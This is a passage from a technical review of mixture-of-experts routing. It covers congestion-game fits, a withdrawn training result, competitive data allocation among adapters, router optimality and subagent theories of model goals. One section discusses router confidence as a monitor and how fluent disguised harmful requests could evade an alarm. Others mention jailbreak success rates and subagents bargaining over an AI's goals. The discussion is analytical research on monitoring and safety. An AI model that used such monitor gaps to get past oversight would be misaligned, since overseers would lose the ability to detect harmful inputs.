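| 0.2 | 55.0% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

Even when one expert receives nearly three quarters of the tokens, the last two columns differ by less than a percentage point.

### A withdrawn result about competition during training

Mouzouni fitted the game to each of the 16 layers in 14 checkpoints of OLMoE, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, for a total of 224 cases. Each checkpoint processed the same 50 short texts. Mouzouni used the router's average score for an expert as its quality and the average probability as its load, then fitted temperature and congestion together.

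The fitted congestion was zero in 223 of the 224 cases, but congestion may still be present, because the loads cannot identify it separately from temperature. Setting congestion to 10 instead of 0 and refitting the temperature changed the error of the fit by at most 0.031, which is less than the 0.096 difference, by the same measure, between the loads from two samples of text in the finished model. The fit also takes the router scores as given, although balancing pressure may have shaped them.

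The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported that estimated congestion rose from 14 to between 36 and 39 during training and later fell from 27 to 9, as if the pressure to balance first affected the router strongly and then less so. Mouzouni withdrew this result in the November revision because it came from a flaw in the method, which divided the router scores by their average absolute value. Adding the same number to every score does not affect routing, but it changed the estimate. At one checkpoint, adding 0.5 raised the estimated congestion from 31.5 to 76.0.

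The corrected analysis found a smaller change, with the effective temperature falling from 0.95 to 0.90 in the first 25,000 steps and then rising to 1.08 in the released model. Mouzouni does not interpret this as a change in balancing pressure, because the evenness of the actual loads barely changed after the first few checkpoints. The evidence also comes from only one model and 50 texts totaling 673 tokens. Congestion might be easier to identify in a model with less even loads.

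Even a clear positive result would have provided little evidence about whether experts compete with each other, because the game models tokens crowding onto experts and the experts have no choices or payoffs in it.

### Letting experts compete for training data

*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi, 2026) models the experts as players in a game. The experts are seven adapters (small sets of added parameters) for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The game assigns whole prompts, rather than single tokens, to the adapters.

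Each prompt has a position in a space of seven traits, such as privacy and attempted jailbreaks. Each expert also has a position, xᵢ, and its influence f on a prompt *b* depends on how close the two are. The expert's share of the prompt is

share of expert *i* = f(xᵢ, b) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, b)

Each expert's position shifts to increase that expert's average share. The shares of each prompt sum to one, so one expert can gain only if others lose share. The game never uses the experts' prediction errors.

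Lovett and colleagues derive when experts that start at the same position will separate. For a bell-shaped influence of width σ and a single trait with variance V, their condition reduces to

(N − 2)/(N − 1) · V/σ² > 1

With seven experts, this holds when σ is below about 0.91 standard deviations of the prompts. An expert with a narrow influence can gain by moving toward prompts that the others barely reach, since it can't reach most prompts from the center as an expert with a wide influence can. With two experts the left side is zero, so they stay together however narrow their influence is.

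The shares then determine how much each prompt counts in each adapter's training and which adapter handles a new prompt. This resembles the separate error function from 1991, except that the game sets the weights instead of a learned router. On about 90% of test prompts, the expert with the largest share also had the lowest prediction error. When the researchers shuffled the shares between prompts, this fell to about 15%, close to the one in seven expected by chance.

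The 90% result shows that the allocation works as planned, but it is not very surprising. The researchers built the seven traits from the labels of the seven benchmarks that supplied the prompts, so an adapter trained mostly on privacy prompts should predict them best. With this allocation, a developer knows in advance which adapter will learn from which data, which is useful in practice. When the researchers traced harmful behavior to one adapter and retrained only that one, the success rate of attacks on a standard test fell from 51% to 2%, and the model still followed instructions.

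The experiment shows that competition for training data can create specialists when a developer designs it to, but not that experts in ordinary models specialize for this reason. The adapters also compete only over which data they learn from, and training still rewards each one for predicting that data, not for opposing the others.

### Does the router select the best experts?

If experts competed on merit, the router would usually select the most useful ones for each token. Yoon and colleagues tested this by comparing the router's choices with alternative sets of the same number of experts. For each token of a correct solution, they drew 32 alternative sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts and measured the probability of the next token under each choice.

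The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on difficult mathematics problems. Yoon and colleagues grouped the tokens by the average probability that the alternatives gave them: above 90% (confident), between 50% and 90% (ambiguous), and 50% or less (fragile).

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Router's choice was the best | Probability with router's choice | Probability with best choice |
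|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly matters on most tokens but matters a lot on fragile ones. On fragile tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 choices compared less often than the 3% expected by chance. In the other three models, the best alternative also beat the router's choice on fragile tokens, by 12 points in gpt-oss-20b, 21 in OLMoE and 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

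These gaps exaggerate how much a better router could gain. The highest of 33 results would exceed a typical one even if no choice were better on average. The router's choice ranked in the top ten on 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly above the 30% expected by chance, so it was about average. It rarely came first, possibly because the alternatives are random variations around it and the best result tends to come from one of the larger variations. The test also gives higher scores to choices that favor the token the model happened to write, although other tokens might have led to equally good solutions.

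Yoon and colleagues attribute the router's weakness to a lack of information during training about experts that did not run. The load-balancing loss does not supply this information because it depends on how often the router uses each expert, not on which expert would have predicted a particular token better.

To check whether the router could learn to make better choices, they retrained only the last layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions, using comparisons with sampled alternatives. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition problems under most limits on the number of attempts. On Qwen3's original solutions, however, the new router's choice was still the best for only 1.9% of fragile tokens. Some of the missed performance therefore comes from routing, but the experiment does not show how much.

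These results make it hard to interpret router scores as the outcome of competition between experts. When two experts have close scores on a difficult token, the router may lack the information to predict which would help more.

### Router confidence as a warning sign

Router scores might still reveal that an input is unusual. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 sequences of web text and measured router confidence, the highest probability the router gives any expert. Confidence was lower on the scrambled text than on the original.

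Their explanation is that, during training, the router's rows come to align with the directions in which the vectors of real text vary most. Vectors from scrambled text lie less along those directions, so the experts' scores are closer together. In the introduction's four-expert example, halving all the scores would lower the router's confidence from 0.61 to 0.43 without changing which two experts it selects, so a monitor that recorded only the selection would miss the change.

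Recording confidence takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the scores anyway. But scrambled text is an easy test, and the model's own word predictions would probably also reveal it. A disguised harmful request can be fluent. Fang found that Qwen3's router spread harmful requests over fewer experts than harmless ones, so an alarm for unusually spread-out routing might miss them. A useful monitor would have to catch realistic attacks without too many false alarms, and the experiment with 16 scrambled sequences didn't measure either rate.

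The experiment also gives a reason not to treat low confidence as a sign of inner conflict. Shuffling a news article brings the experts' scores closer together, even though it creates no conflict between helping and refusing.

### Do any experts have conflicting goals?

Experts in an ordinary language model share one training loss, so no expert has an objective of its own. However, two terms of that loss can conflict in their effect on the router. Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* describes how balancing can send tokens to experts that are not the best match for them, which puts balanced use in competition with good routing.

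Experts trained on a shared loss could still develop conflicting tendencies because they learn from different tokens. One might favor refusal while another favors compliance. Finding two such experts would not show that they have rival goals, because the blended error allows their outputs to miss the target in opposite directions as long as the differences cancel, as the outputs of 0 and 2 did. One expert's push toward refusal and another's push away from it could be parts of a single well-adjusted response. Zhang and colleagues also found that refusing and complying used nearly the same experts, which is hard to reconcile with two rival groups.

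Some researchers do treat a neural network as a coalition of subagents. The most developed version is by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each subagent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, with the more probable outcomes being the ones it prefers. The subagents combine into the whole model's distribution by multiplication:

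P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · …

The exponents are weights that sum to one. A subagent benefits from joining if the average of log Pᵢ is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that two subagents with different preferences cannot both benefit when there are only two outcomes, such as refusing and complying. With three or more outcomes, a combination can benefit every subagent.

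This framework could in principle describe experts. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, and experts' outputs also add up in the residual stream before the final layer turns them into word scores. But Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. Suppose a model refuses 50% of the time, asks for clarification 30% of the time and complies 20% of the time. Two equally weighted subagents reproduce this behavior exactly:

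| | Refuses | Asks | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious subagent | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Less cautious subagent | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Whole model | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The split comes from arithmetic alone and requires no knowledge of the model's internal structure. Many other pairs would work equally well, so a successful split is not evidence that the model contains these two subagents. Lee and colleagues themselves note that the subagents need not correspond to identifiable circuits in a trained model.

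Other work on subagents is even further from routing. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose agents that choose actions through an internal market of subagents, and argue that such markets can be seen as generalizing neural networks. The essay *Coalitional agency* considers subagents that bargain over an AI system's goals. It assumes they have some awareness of their situation, which it considers plausible for high-level subagents such as broad worldviews but less so for lower-level ones. An expert that is a single feed-forward network in one of 48 layers would be a very low-level subagent.

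No published work appears to apply these theories to the routing of an ordinary trained model. Lovett and colleagues mention systems that assign batches to experts by auction or use bargaining to merge experts, but the designers of those systems chose the payoffs.

To show that a trained model has conflicting goals, researchers would first have to identify two groups of experts on one set of requests. They would then check, on new requests about other topics, that each group's output still pushed toward the same outcome as before, and that strengthening the group moved the model's answers toward that outcome. The two groups should also oppose each other more strongly on requests where helping conflicts with refusing than on equally difficult requests without that conflict. Router scores alone can't establish this, because they record which experts run but not what those experts contribute.
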